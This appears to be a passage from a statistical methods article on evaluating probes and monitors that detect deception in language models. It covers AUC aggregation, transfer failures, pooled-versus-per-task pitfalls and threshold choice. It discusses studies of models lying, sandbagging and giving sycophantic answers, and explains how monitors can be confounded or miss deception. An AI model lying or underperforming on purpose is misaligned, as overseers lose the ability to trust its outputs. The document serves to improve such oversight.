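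The same problem occurs in real data. In *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) studied a model that predicts death after a traumatic brain injury, using 2,081 patients from 35 European hospitals. They computed a generalised AUC within each hospital. The average across hospitals was 0.75 with equal weights and 0.84 with weights of 1/SE², partly because one small hospital had an unusually small standard error.

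They recommended considering a random-effects analysis, which uses weights of 1/(SE² + τ²). When τ is large compared with the standard errors, the weights are nearly equal. The analysis gave a mean AUC of 0.77, with a prediction interval of 0.60 to 0.95 for a new hospital. The model therefore probably ranks patients better than chance in almost any similar hospital, but by an amount that varies a great deal.

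For probes, equal weights are usually easiest to interpret because each kind of deception then counts the same. A kind that is much more common in deployment can get more weight, but evaluators should decide this before looking at the results.

### These tasks or new ones

The table at the beginning gives an interval of 0.47 to 0.53 for the probe with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.25. That interval applies if the ten tasks are the only ones of interest. The only uncertainty then comes from which responses ended up in each dataset, so enough responses per task would make the interval arbitrarily narrow.

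If the ten tasks are instead a sample from a larger population of tasks, a different ten would have given a different mean. The AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.264, so the standard error of the mean is 0.264/√10, or 0.083. Multiplying that by 2.26 gives the margin for a 95% interval of about 0.31 to 0.69. Narrowing the interval would require more tasks, since almost all the variation is between tasks and more responses per task would barely change it.

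So the same results can support a precise statement about these ten tasks but hardly any conclusion about tasks in general. Moustafa and colleagues' four AUCs are an extreme case. If we treat them as a sample of tasks in general, their mean of 0.46 has a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.95, which excludes almost no possible AUC.

The choice between the two approaches depends on the question, and Cochrane advises against basing it on a heterogeneity test. Someone comparing two probes on an agreed benchmark can treat its tasks as fixed. Someone who wants to know how a probe will handle a new form of deception needs the wider interval, and even that may be too optimistic, because researchers build the deception datasets they can rather than drawing them at random. Kumar, for instance, planned a sandbagging dataset, but the models hardly ever answered the same question correctly when asked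 to be honest and incorrectly when asked to underperform, so at most one usable example per model remained.

The interval for the mean is also narrower than the range of results on single tasks, and readers often confuse the two. With enough tasks, the mean could be known to within 0.01 while a new task might still have an AUC of 0.25 or 0.75. Cochrane warns that an average may be misleading when results differ in direction, as they do when some tasks have AUCs above 0.5 and others below it.

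### A transfer study with three datasets

In August 2026, an independent researcher published a study in which transfer was near chance on average, but the average hid a strongly inverted ranking. The study used three datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The role-playing dataset has 84 honest and 203 deceptive dialogues, the insider-trading dataset 80 and 91, and the sandbagging dataset 512 and 420.

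Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote all the responses. The researcher ran them through five smaller models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, three from the Llama family and two from Google's Gemma family, so these models processed lies that another model had written. The researcher recorded their activations at a layer 27.5% of the way through each network, averaged them over the response, and trained a logistic probe on each dataset.

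Before testing transfer, the researcher recomputed nine AUCs that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had published, using their released scores, and got exactly the same values. This confirmed the AUC calculation but not the new probes. For the probes, the researcher had set a minimum AUC of 0.94 on held-out role-playing dialogues with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A single split into training and test data gave AUCs from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the random seed, probably because the test data had only about 17 honest dialogues. The researcher therefore switched to five-fold cross-validation, which holds out a different fifth of the data in each of five rounds.

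The result was 0.9365, just below the minimum. The shortfall is about a quarter of a standard error, so it isn't evidence that the code was faulty. But the check failed by the researcher's own rule, and the study went ahead anyway.

On held-out examples from the training dataset, the mean AUC was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. The researcher then applied each probe to the two other datasets, which gave six transfers for each of five models. The mean over these 30 tests was 0.468, and 11 of them were below 0.5. The lowest came from training on role-playing and testing on sandbagging:

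| Model | AUC on sandbagging | AUC with the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.205 | 0.795 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.221 | 0.779 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.157 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 0.186 | 0.814 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 0.273 | 0.727 |

The standard errors were between 0.012 and 0.016, so all five AUCs were at least 14 standard errors below 0.5. They average 0.21, and the other 25 average 0.52. The overall mean is below 0.5 only because of this one combination of datasets.

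The 30 tests are far from independent. All five models read identical text, and each dataset was the test set ten times. If deceptive answers in the sandbagging dataset differ from honest ones in length, all five models process that same difference. Five inverted rankings are therefore much weaker evidence than five separate experiments. For predicting results on a new kind of deception, the sample size is closer to the 3 datasets than to the 30 tests.

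The study is also one person's unreviewed work, and its results depend on details of the method. For the same transfer on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Yoo and Skapars got an AUC of 0.606 at a deeper layer, and the researcher found in a follow-up that the AUC changes greatly depending on which tokens are averaged. The study does not contradict the high AUCs that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported, because they tested the much larger model that had written the responses.

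### Similar results elsewhere

Kumar's study, published in May 2026, found the same mixture with different models and data. It used four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and three datasets: factual questions with instructions to answer honestly or falsely, role-play that requires deception, and answers that contradict the model's estimated beliefs. Unlike the August study, it took activations from the last token of responses that the tested models had mostly written themselves.

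| Trained on | Tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Factual questions | Contradicted beliefs | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | Factual questions | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play | Contradicted beliefs | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | Factual questions | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
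| Contradicted beliefs | Role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

The 24 AUCs average 0.517, but their standard deviation is 0.21. The last row looks like the invented probe with an AUC of 0.50 everywhere. The second row has three strongly inverted rankings and one fairly good one, so its mean of 0.33 describes none of the four models.

A probe might fail to transfer because the best layer for one dataset is not the best for another. Kumar tested this on the two largest models by retraining each probe at the target dataset's best layer. The mean transfer AUC fell by 0.048 for the 12B model and 0.028 for the 27B model. One probe on the 27B model, trained on contradicted beliefs, still scored only 0.298 on the factual questions. Kumar concludes that the datasets involve different directions in the activations. However, the paper gives the mean AUCs before retraining as 0.711 and 0.602,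 whereas the matrix above gives 0.575 and 0.418 for the same two models. This discrepancy is unexplained, so the size of the change is uncertain.

Deception may be an especially difficult case. Kirch and colleagues, in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, tested probes for eight language model behaviours. When the test data came from a different domain, the AUC fell most for deception.

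Transfer does not always fall to chance, though. Anthropic fine-tuned language models as lie detectors on half of a set of lie types and tested them on the other half. Their AUC was about 0.70 to 0.75 on the new types, compared with 0.95 on the types used in training.

### Why transfer fails or reverses

One explanation for near-chance transfer is that the datasets share no signal. The probe's scores would then be unrelated to the new labels, and each AUC would differ from 0.5 only by sampling error. This fits the results for Kumar's probes trained on contradicted beliefs and tested on role-play. It does not fit an AUC of 0.157 with a standard error below 0.02, which requires something that separates the classes in both datasets.

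The probe may be detecting a cue other than deception, such as length or format, that goes with deception in one dataset and with honesty in another. Suppose deceptive and honest responses differ in two features, each with independent noise and a standard deviation of 1. The first feature reflects deception, and deceptive responses score 1 higher on it on average in both datasets. The second reflects length, and deceptive responses average 2 higher on it in role-playing, where they are longer, and 2 lower in sandbagging, where they are shorter.

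The best linear probe for role-playing gives the deception feature a weight of 1 and the length feature a weight of 2, and its AUC is Φ(5/√10) = 0.94. On sandbagging, the difference between the class means is 1 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −3, so the AUC is Φ(−3/√10) = 0.17. The ranking is inverted even though the probe correctly gives the deception feature a positive weight. A probe trained on equal amounts of both datasets would ignore length and get an AUC of 0.76 on each.

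Such cues are plausible because, in the August study, role-playing took the form of free dialogue, while sandbagging took the form of structured multiple-choice answers. Probes trained on sandbagging also reached AUCs of 0.99 to 1.00 on held-out sandbagging responses, even with the 1B model, which suggests that the classes differ in something easy to detect.

Kumar found more direct evidence. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers to factual questions, the model gave the correct answer despite being told to lie. The probe detected these as well as it detected actual lies, with AUCs of at least 0.998 for both in the two models tested. The probe therefore seems to detect the instruction to deceive, or the state this puts the model in. That cue would be missing from a dataset without such an instruction. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues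 describe a similar failure in detectors that read only text. Recall for sandbagging fell from 89% to 2% when the honest and deceptive responses came from the same model, because the detectors had learned to tell models apart.

Good transfer can also depend on surface cues. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested them on lies about another, such as science. All six transfers had an AUC of 1.000, but the subjects shared a template, and the probes may have detected only its structure.

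Another possibility is that the datasets share a relevant signal but the probe reads it in the wrong direction. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, built a dataset in which this is likely. They told Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that the user expects false statements, and labelled true statements as lies. A probe trained on these labels had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, as expected if it had learned to recognise truth and label it as lying.

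Probes trained on ordinary statements also did poorly on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. But a single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Failed transfer therefore shows only that training on one dataset didn't find a common direction, which may still exist.

Ying and colleagues also found a good predictor of transfer. They compared a probe's direction *w*₁ with the direction *w*₂ of a probe trained on the target task, using

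*w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₂ / √(*w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₁ × *w*₂ᵀΣ*w*₂),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the target task's activations. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target responses. It predicted the transferred probe's AUC almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). A correlation near zero goes with an AUC near 0.5, and a negative correlation goes with an inverted ranking. The correlation does not reveal whether the two probes share a representation of deception or merely a cue, however.

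Dataset-specific cues seem the most likely main cause of the inversion from role-playing to sandbagging, given that the formats are very different and the AUCs within sandbagging are nearly perfect. But the study did not isolate any cue, and a shared signal could also be present. Testing the same kind of deception in several formats, with length and wording balanced between the classes, would help separate these explanations.

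### Inverted rankings and missing labels

A reliably inverted ranking contains as much information about the labels as the same ranking reversed. Reversing the sign of the role-playing probes would raise their AUCs on sandbagging to between 0.73 and 0.84. Without that change, such a probe can do worse than flagging responses at random. If honest and deceptive scores are normally distributed with equal spread and the AUC is 0.157, a threshold that flags 1% of honest responses would catch fewer than 1 in 10,000 deceptive ones.

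Deciding whether to reverse the sign requires labelled examples from the new task, because you can't tell from the scores alone whether the high ones belong to lies or to honest answers. Results from other models can't replace those labels. In Kumar's data, the probe trained on factual questions was inverted on contradicted beliefs for three model sizes but not for the 12B model. Reversing the sign for the 12B model based on the 1B and 4B results would have lowered its AUC from 0.753 to 0.247.

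Detecting a strong inversion takes few labels. With a true AUC of 0.25, ten deceptive and ten honest examples would give an AUC below 0.5 about 99% of the time. But ten confirmed cases may not exist for a form of deception that nobody has yet caught.

As with a single AUC, choosing the sign after seeing the test labels inflates the mean. For ten probes with a true AUC of 0.5 and 50 examples per class, always taking the better sign would produce a mean of about 0.546, which is about 2.5 standard errors above chance.

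## Pooling examples or averaging tasks

A mean AUC compares deceptive responses only with honest responses from the same task. Many studies put the responses from all tasks into one list and compute a pooled AUC. This also compares deceptive responses from one task with honest responses from another, and in a large suite these cross-task pairs far outnumber the same-task pairs. A probe can therefore have a high pooled AUC and a mean AUC at chance, or the reverse.

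### The pairs behind a pooled AUC

Suppose task *j* contains *n*₁ⱼ positives and *n*₀ⱼ negatives, and the whole suite contains *N*₁ positives and *N*₀ negatives. The pooled AUC is the share of all *N*₁ × *N*₀ positive–negative pairs in which the positive scores higher. We can sort these pairs by the task *j* of the positive and the task *k* of the negative, which gives *n*₁ⱼ × *n*₀ₖ pairs for each combination. Let *A*ⱼₖ be the probability that a random positive from task *j* outscores a random negative from task *k*. Adding up the correct pairs from every combination and dividing by the total gives

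pooled AUC = Σⱼ Σₖ (*n*₁ⱼ *n*₀ₖ / (*N*₁ *N*₀)) × *A*ⱼₖ.

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, derive the same formula for groups of people. Only the terms with *j* = *k*, which are the per-task AUCs, measure detection within a task. The other terms also depend on whether the probe scores one task's examples higher than another's. With ten tasks of equal size, each with half its examples deceptive, the per-task AUCs together make up 10% of the weight in the pooled AUC.

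For an extreme example, take two tasks with 100 responses each, where the probe scores every response in the "high" task above every response in the "low" task. In the first case, the probe ranks responses at chance within each task, and 90% of the responses in the high task are deceptive, compared with 10% in the low task. In the second case, the probe ranks responses perfectly within each task, but 10% of the responses in the high task are deceptive, compared with 90% in the low task.

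| Deceptive response from | Honest response from | Case 1: share of pairs | Case 1: AUC | Case 2: share of pairs | Case 2: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High task | High task | 9% | 0.5 | 9% | 1 |
| High task | Low task | 81% | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| Low task | High task | 1% | 0 | 81% | 0 |
| Low task | Low task | 9% | 0.5 | 9% | 1 |
| **All** | **All** | **100%** | **0.90** | **100%** | **0.19** |

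Pooled AUC and mean per-task AUC can rank two probes in opposite orders, even on the same dataset. Suppose a dataset has two tasks of equal size, one 90% deceptive and the other 10%. A probe that can't detect deception within either task but gives the mostly deceptive task higher scores has a pooled AUC of 0.90 and a mean AUC of 0.5. A probe that detects deception perfectly within each task but gives the mostly honest task higher scores has a pooled AUC of 0.19 and a mean AUC of 1.

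This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) links pooled AUCs to this paradox for scores that predict whether a model's answer is right. The paper reports pooled AUCs for completeness but not as its main results, because pooling can reverse the ranking of two methods.

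If half the examples in each task are deceptive, each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the pairs. The pooled AUC is then 0.25 plus half the mean AUC, so a perfect ranking within each task gives 0.75 and a chance-level ranking gives 0.5. With ten such tasks whose score ranges do not overlap, even a perfect ranking within every task gives only 0.55. The pooled AUC can therefore be near 0.5 even when the probe detects deception very well within each task. The mean AUC can also be near 0.5 when strong results in opposite directions cancel out.

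*Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Janes, Longton and Pepe, 2009) shows both effects with an invented medical test used at two centres. The test separates sick from healthy people equally well at both, but readings are higher at one. When 83% of the people at that centre are sick, compared with 36% at the other, the pooled ROC curve overstates how well the test works at each centre. When half the people at each centre are sick, the pooled curve understates it.

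### Scores that mainly tell tasks apart

Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, found a large effect of this kind in a related field. They wanted to predict how hard a task is for an AI agent (a language model with software that lets it act) without running the agent. Their data cover 497 agents and 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. They fitted a model from educational testing that gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β. In this model, the probability of success is σ(θ − β), where σ is the sigmoid function.

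To test a set of predicted difficulties, one can score each attempt as the agent's ability minus the task's predicted difficulty, then compute the AUC for separating successful attempts from failed ones. Krsteski and Meyer did this for four sets of difficulties and measured how often each set put two tasks from the same benchmark in the right order.

| Difficulty given to each task | AUC | Task pairs in the right order within a benchmark |
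|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the outcomes | 0.937 | 100% |
| Average of its benchmark | 0.806 | 0% |
| The same for every task | 0.715 | 0% |
| Shuffled | 0.610 | 50% |

If every task has the same predicted difficulty, that difficulty cancels in every comparison. The AUC is then the probability that the agent in a random successful attempt has a higher ability than the agent in a random failed one. It is 0.715 because abler agents succeed more often. Benchmark averages raise it to 0.806, since some benchmarks are harder than others, but they can't rank two tasks within a benchmark either. (Both get 0% in the last column because this measure counts ties as errors. With half credit for ties, they would get 50%.)

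On these data, a new method with an AUC of 0.80 would do slightly worse than giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark, even though 0.80 looks good compared with 0.5.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that predict, while an agent is working, whether it will fail. The same agent attempts each task several times in the paper's datasets, so failed and successful runs of the same task can be compared. But in the main datasets, more than 99.93% of the pairs in the pooled AUC compare runs from different combinations of model and task.

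They tested a predictor on about 80,000 programming runs, using only the failure rate for each run's combination of model and task and nothing from the run itself. Its pooled AUC was 0.945, but within tasks it is at chance because it gives every run of a task the same score. A predictor that read the first five turns of a run had a pooled AUC of 0.686 and a within-task AUC of 0.543. On another dataset, pooled AUCs were between 0.660 and 0.672, while within-task AUCs stayed between 0.49 and 0.51 even after 20 turns.

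Probes on activations have the same problem. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) re-examined the claim that a probe can predict from the first few tokens of a model's reasoning whether its answer will be right. The paper used 128 mathematics problems, with 256 solutions to each from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. A probe on the first four tokens had a pooled AUC of 0.849, close to the 0.84 that an earlier study reported for a similar probe.

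Bulut then applied the same probe within each of the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong solutions. The average AUC was 0.496 (interval 0.466 to 0.527) when he weighted each problem by its number of wrong solutions, and 0.515 when he weighted by the number of pairs. The probe had apparently learned which problems are hard, but almost nothing about individual attempts.

Early activations can still contain some information about an attempt. When Bulut subtracted each problem's mean activation before training, the average within-problem AUC was still at chance after four tokens but reached 0.556 after 32. Probes trained separately for each problem reached AUCs of 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens on three of the 22 problems. In two of these three, the wrong solutions were much shorter than the right ones, probably because the model answered without reasoning.

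One of Bulut's baselines has a pooled AUC of 0.981 but an AUC of exactly 0 within each problem. It scores each solution by the share of the other 255 solutions to the same problem that are correct. As in the earlier example of a probe that had learned nothing, holding out a correct solution lowers its own score, so each correct solution scores below every incorrect solution to the same problem.

With only one response per problem, no pair of responses comes from the same problem, so a within-problem AUC can't be computed. We can instead test whether the probe improves on a baseline that uses only the question. In Bulut's experiment with two small models, a question-only baseline had an AUC of 0.83, and adding early signals from the run raised it to 0.85. The interval for the improvement was −0.05 to 0.17, which includes both no benefit and a moderate one.

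### Labels that follow the source

Cross-task pairs are most misleading when most of the deceptive examples come from one source and most of the honest ones from another. In the sandbagging study by Lin and colleagues, the sources were the models that wrote the text. The detectors were probes on text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a text. Their recall fell from 89% (95% interval 82% to 94%) to 2% (0% to 8%) under same-model controls, a drop far larger than sampling error.

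The probes could also distinguish one model's honest responses from another's. If most deceptive responses in a test come from one model and most honest ones from another, a probe can therefore score well just by telling the models apart. Lin and colleagues recommend testing on responses from the same model and checking how well a detector separates honest responses from different models.

They found a related confound in trusted monitoring, where a trusted model rates how suspicious another model's output is. Wrong answers received higher suspicion ratings (correlation −0.66), so they also recommend controlling for whether an answer is correct. A method they call cross-context consistency did better, catching 67% of sandbagging at a 5% false positive rate. So at least part of the signal remains when the evaluation accounts for these confounds.

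The strongly inverted transfer from role-playing to sandbagging may have a similar explanation. In September 2026, the researcher who found it published a follow-up testing whether the result depended on the format of the responses and on which tokens were averaged. One version of the test left the sandbagging responses unchanged. Another kept the original labels but replaced each response with a fixed sentence stating only the selected answer.

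The researcher chose the design using other models, then ran it unchanged on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 912 sandbagging responses. Each way of averaging had its own probe, trained on role-playing data.

| Tokens averaged | AUC, original response | AUC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same edit raised the AUC with one way of averaging and lowered it with the other. The two changes differ by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448), or by 0.395 after the researcher corrected an error in how the code had assembled some training responses. This doesn't prove that format caused the inversion, because the fixed sentence also removed the model's reasoning, and the two rows use different probes.

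The dataset itself also has a problem. Its questions come from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. Nearly all the deceptive responses (all but 21) are to WMDP questions, and nearly all the honest ones (all but 29) are to MMLU questions. A score based only on which test a question came from has an AUC of 0.946.

These figures imply that only about 10% of the deceptive–honest pairs come from the same source, so perfect ranking within both sources would contribute only about 0.10 to the overall AUC. The AUC of 0.221 for original responses is compatible with any ranking within the sources, from perfect to fully inverted. A probe could produce it just by scoring general-knowledge answers higher than answers about hazardous topics.

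When the researcher looked at each source separately, the fixed sentence raised the AUC with whole-response averaging and lowered it with the last four tokens in both sources, so the mix of sources cannot fully explain this pattern. But this check covers only the changes in AUC, not the original inversion. The sources had only 21 and 29 exceptions, so each within-source AUC has a standard error of about 0.06. The researcher also could not rule out that the probes use the source as a cue.

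### Combining the per-task AUCs

Leaving out cross-task pairs removes this problem, but someone still has to decide how much each task counts. Suppose a probe has an AUC of 0.99 on task A, with 100 deceptive and 100 honest responses, and 0.50 on task B, with 20 deceptive and 180 honest responses. Depending on the weights, the combined AUC can be almost anything between these two values.

| Way of combining | Result | Question it answers |
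|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per task | 0.745 | How well does the probe rank responses on an average task in this suite? |
| Weight by number of pairs | 0.86 | How often is a random same-task pair in the right order? |
| Weight by number of positives | 0.91 | How often does a random deceptive response outscore an honest one from its own task? |
| Weight by precision (1/SE²) | 0.98 | If all tasks had the same true AUC, what would it be? |
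| Average on the d′ scale | 0.88 | What AUC corresponds to the average separation between the classes? |
| Worst task | 0.50 | How badly does the probe do on its weakest task? |

The pooled AUC would be 0.88 if all the scores on task A were above those on task B, and 0.41 if they were all below.

Equal weights remain a good default. Weighting by pairs makes a task's influence depend heavily on how many examples someone happened to collect, because the number of pairs is the product of the two class sizes. One of Natarajan and colleagues' datasets has 4.5 times as many responses as another (560 versus 125) but would get 22 times the weight. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues weight by pairs in their within-task AUC, which is reasonable when the groups are hundreds of similar programming tasks with only a few runs each. It is less suitable for a suite of ten very different kinds of deception.

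Precision weighting again gives more weight to the extreme AUC, so task B has almost no influence. It also estimates a single true AUC for both tasks, which makes little sense for this probe because their true AUCs clearly differ.

To average on the d′ scale, we convert each AUC with d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC). An AUC of 0.99 corresponds to a d′ of 3.29 and an AUC of 0.50 to a d′ of 0. The average d′ is 1.65, which converts back to an AUC of about 0.88. This is much higher than the direct average of 0.745 because the step from 0.98 to 0.99 is larger on the d′ scale than the step from 0.50 to 0.55.

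The choice of scale can change which probe looks better. A probe with an AUC of 0.80 on both tasks has a higher direct average than one with 0.99 on task A and 0.50 on task B (0.80 against 0.745), but a lower average on the d′ scale (0.80 against 0.88). The d′ average is also very sensitive to small differences between AUCs close to 1. If the AUC on task A were 0.999 instead of 0.99, the d′ average would rise from 0.88 to 0.94. If it were exactly 1, as often happens on small datasets, d′ would be infinite. The d′ scale is useful for studying signal strength when scores are roughly normal, but a direct average is easier to interpret as a summary of how often the probe ranks responses correctly.

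Weighting by the number of positives comes from the covariate-adjusted ROC curve, which Janes and Pepe (2006), in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*, proposed for medical tests. A covariate is a variable such as age or test centre that may affect the readings. For probes, it would be the task. To draw the curve, one sets a separate threshold for each task so that every task has the same false positive rate *t*. The height of the curve at *t* is the share of all positives that score above the threshold for their own task:

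adjusted ROC(*t*) = Σⱼ (*n*₁ⱼ / *N*₁) × ROCⱼ(*t*).

You can also get the same curve by replacing each score with its percentile among the honest responses to the same task, then drawing an ordinary pooled ROC curve. A score of 0.3 might be at the 95th percentile on one task and the 20th on another. After the replacement, an offset between tasks no longer matters, and the area under the curve is the average percentile of the deceptive responses.

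Janes and Pepe give the example of PSA, a protein measured in a blood test for prostate cancer. Men with cancer tend to be older, and older men tend to have more PSA. Part of the test's performance on the pooled ROC curve therefore comes from age, which a doctor already knows. The adjusted curve shows how well PSA separates men with cancer from men of the same age without it.

Janes and colleagues consider the area under this curve less useful than its height at a false positive rate that matters in practice, because the area measures how well a test picks out the diseased person from a pair, which nobody has to do. The same applies to monitors, where the height is easy to interpret: if each task's threshold is set to give 1% false alarms, the height of the adjusted curve at 1% is the share of deceptive responses that the monitor catches across all tasks.

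If a probe has to work on every task, its AUC on the worst task may matter more than any average. But the lowest of several noisy AUCs tends to underestimate the true minimum. If a probe has a true AUC of 0.75 on each of ten tasks, with 50 examples per class, its lowest observed AUC will average about 0.67. A study that compares probes by their worst task should therefore report an interval that accounts for the number of tasks.

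A power mean is a compromise. *HateXplain* (2020), a benchmark for detecting hate speech, uses one to combine AUCs for comments about different communities:

*M*ₚ = ((1/*N*) Σ *m*ᵢᵖ)^(1/*p*),

where *m*ᵢ is the AUC for group *i*, and *N* is the number of groups. With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary mean. As *p* becomes more negative, low values count for more, and the result approaches the minimum. For AUCs of 0.99 and 0.50, *p* = −5 gives 0.57. The result has no simple interpretation as a probability, though, and somebody has to choose *p*.

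### One threshold for many tasks

Per-task AUCs can also overstate how well a probe performs. Suppose honest responses to task A have a mean score of 0 and deceptive ones a mean of 2. On task B, both means are 2 points higher. All scores have a standard deviation of 1, and both tasks have equal numbers of honest and deceptive responses. The AUC is 0.92 on each task and would be the same for any offset between the tasks.

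The offset does make a monitor worse if it uses the same threshold for every task. The table compares a single threshold that allows 1% false alarms overall with separate thresholds that each allow 1% false alarms on their own task.

| | Detected, task A | Detected, task B | Detected overall | False alarms, task A | False alarms, task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 2% | 48% | 25% | about 0% | 2% |
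| Separate thresholds | 37% | 37% | 37% | 1% | 1% |

With a single threshold, nearly all false alarms come from task B, and the monitor misses almost every deceptive response to task A. This failure shows up in the pooled AUC, which is only 0.84, but not in the mean AUC. If a monitor has to use one threshold, evaluators should not dismiss a low pooled AUC as a statistical artefact.

In the cross-task terms of the pooled AUC, a deceptive response to task B almost always scores higher than an honest response to task A (0.998), but a deceptive response to task A scores higher than an honest response to task B only half the time. A shared threshold therefore cannot catch many deceptive responses to task A without also flagging many honest responses to task B.

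Fairness researchers use such cross-group AUCs to check whether a classifier treats groups of people differently. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) studies toxic-comment classifiers, which can give higher scores to harmless comments that mention, for example, gay people or Muslims. The paper uses three AUCs for each group. The first uses only comments that mention the group. The second compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that don't, and a low value suggests false alarms. The third compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless comments that don't, and a low value suggests missed toxic comments.

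For ten probe tasks, this would mean comparing each task with the other nine combined, which requires 30 AUCs instead of the 100 in the full decomposition. Borkan and colleagues also point out that an offset does not always harm classification, because one threshold can still separate the classes in every group if they are far enough apart.

Kallus and Zhou show that similar AUCs within groups can hide a large difference between the AUCs for comparisons across groups. They trained a risk score on data about criminal defendants, with a high score predicting that a defendant will not reoffend. The AUC was 0.737 among Black defendants and 0.701 among white defendants. But a Black defendant who did not reoffend outscored a white defendant who committed a violent offence only 60% of the time, while a white defendant who did not reoffend outscored a Black defendant who committed one 81% of the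 time.

Even for a monitor with one threshold, the pooled AUC is only informative if the test has a similar mix of tasks to deployment. In the example with the 2-point offset, the pooled AUC would be 0.98 if 90% of deceptive responses came from task B and 90% of honest ones from task A. With the opposite mix, it would be 0.58, even though the probe's scores on each task would be the same. A researcher who has the cross-task AUCs can calculate the pooled AUC for any other mix by replacing *n*₁ⱼ/*N*₁ and *n*₀ₖ/*N*₀ with the expected shares of deceptive and honest responses from each task.

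It may be better to remove the offset. Janes and Pepe note that using one PSA threshold for everybody produces many more false positives among older men, and that other researchers have suggested a separate threshold for each age group. A monitor could likewise have separate thresholds for programming, customer service and medical questions. Setting them requires only honest responses from each task, which are usually much easier to obtain than confirmed lies. But the monitor has to identify each response's task, and this approach does not help with a kind of task that nobody anticipated.

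Differences between tasks can also be useful information. If deception is more common on one task, it makes sense for someone with limited time to check that task first, and a score that ranks that task's examples higher can get a higher pooled AUC. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared two ways of using predictions when an agent has a limited number of tokens. Choosing which tasks to attempt, based on another model's success rates, solved more tasks than stopping unpromising runs early. Stopping runs helped only if the within-task AUC was at least about 0.84 to 0.93, whereas early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55.

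For deception, the corresponding decisions are which conversations to read and which responses to act on. A score that reflects only whether the topic is risky can help an auditor with the first decision. It would be a poor reason to block a particular response, because every response on that topic would get about the same score.

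## Slicing by task and by difficulty

A mean AUC also depends on which tasks the suite contains. Suppose probe A has an AUC of 0.85 on easy tasks, 0.52 on medium tasks and 0.45 on hard ones. If 20% of the tasks are easy, 30% medium and 50% hard, its mean AUC is 0.55. If 60% are easy, 30% medium and 10% hard, the same probe has a mean AUC of 0.71.

The mix can also reverse a comparison. Probe B in this table is better than probe A at every level of difficulty.

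| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Mean, mostly hard suite | Mean, mostly easy suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Probe B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

If one paper tests A on the mostly easy suite and another tests B on the mostly hard one, the published means are 0.71 and 0.60, so A looks better even though it is the worse probe. Publishing an AUC for each slice (a subset of the results, such as one task or one difficulty band) lets readers avoid this by weighting the slices the same way for both probes.

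The kind of task matters as much as the difficulty. *No Answer Needed* (2025) describes a probe that reads only the question and predicts whether the model will answer correctly. When trained on trivia questions, the probe transferred better than the baselines to every other dataset except GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its average advantage over the baselines therefore depends on how much of the test suite is mathematics.

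### Definitions of difficulty

One measure of a task's difficulty is how long a skilled person needs to complete it. This measure doesn't depend on the tested model's behavior, but different tasks are hard for people and for models. For example, a task that takes a person an hour may be easy for a model whose training data included the answer.

Other models' success rate is a closer guide to what the tested model will find hard, and it takes little effort to measure. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used the success rate of Pythia, an older family of open-weight models, to rank questions on whether one sentence implies another. They ranked addition problems by the size of the smaller number. In each of their 12 datasets, they called the easiest 25% of examples "easy" and the hardest 25% "hard", so a hard addition problem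 and a hard inference question have little in common except their rank within their own datasets.

For deliberate underperformance, the most relevant measure of difficulty is the tested model's own success rate when it tries, because this shows whether the model had any ability that it could hide. Measuring this rate takes several attempts per task, and the measure fails if the model also underperforms in the runs that are supposed to be honest.

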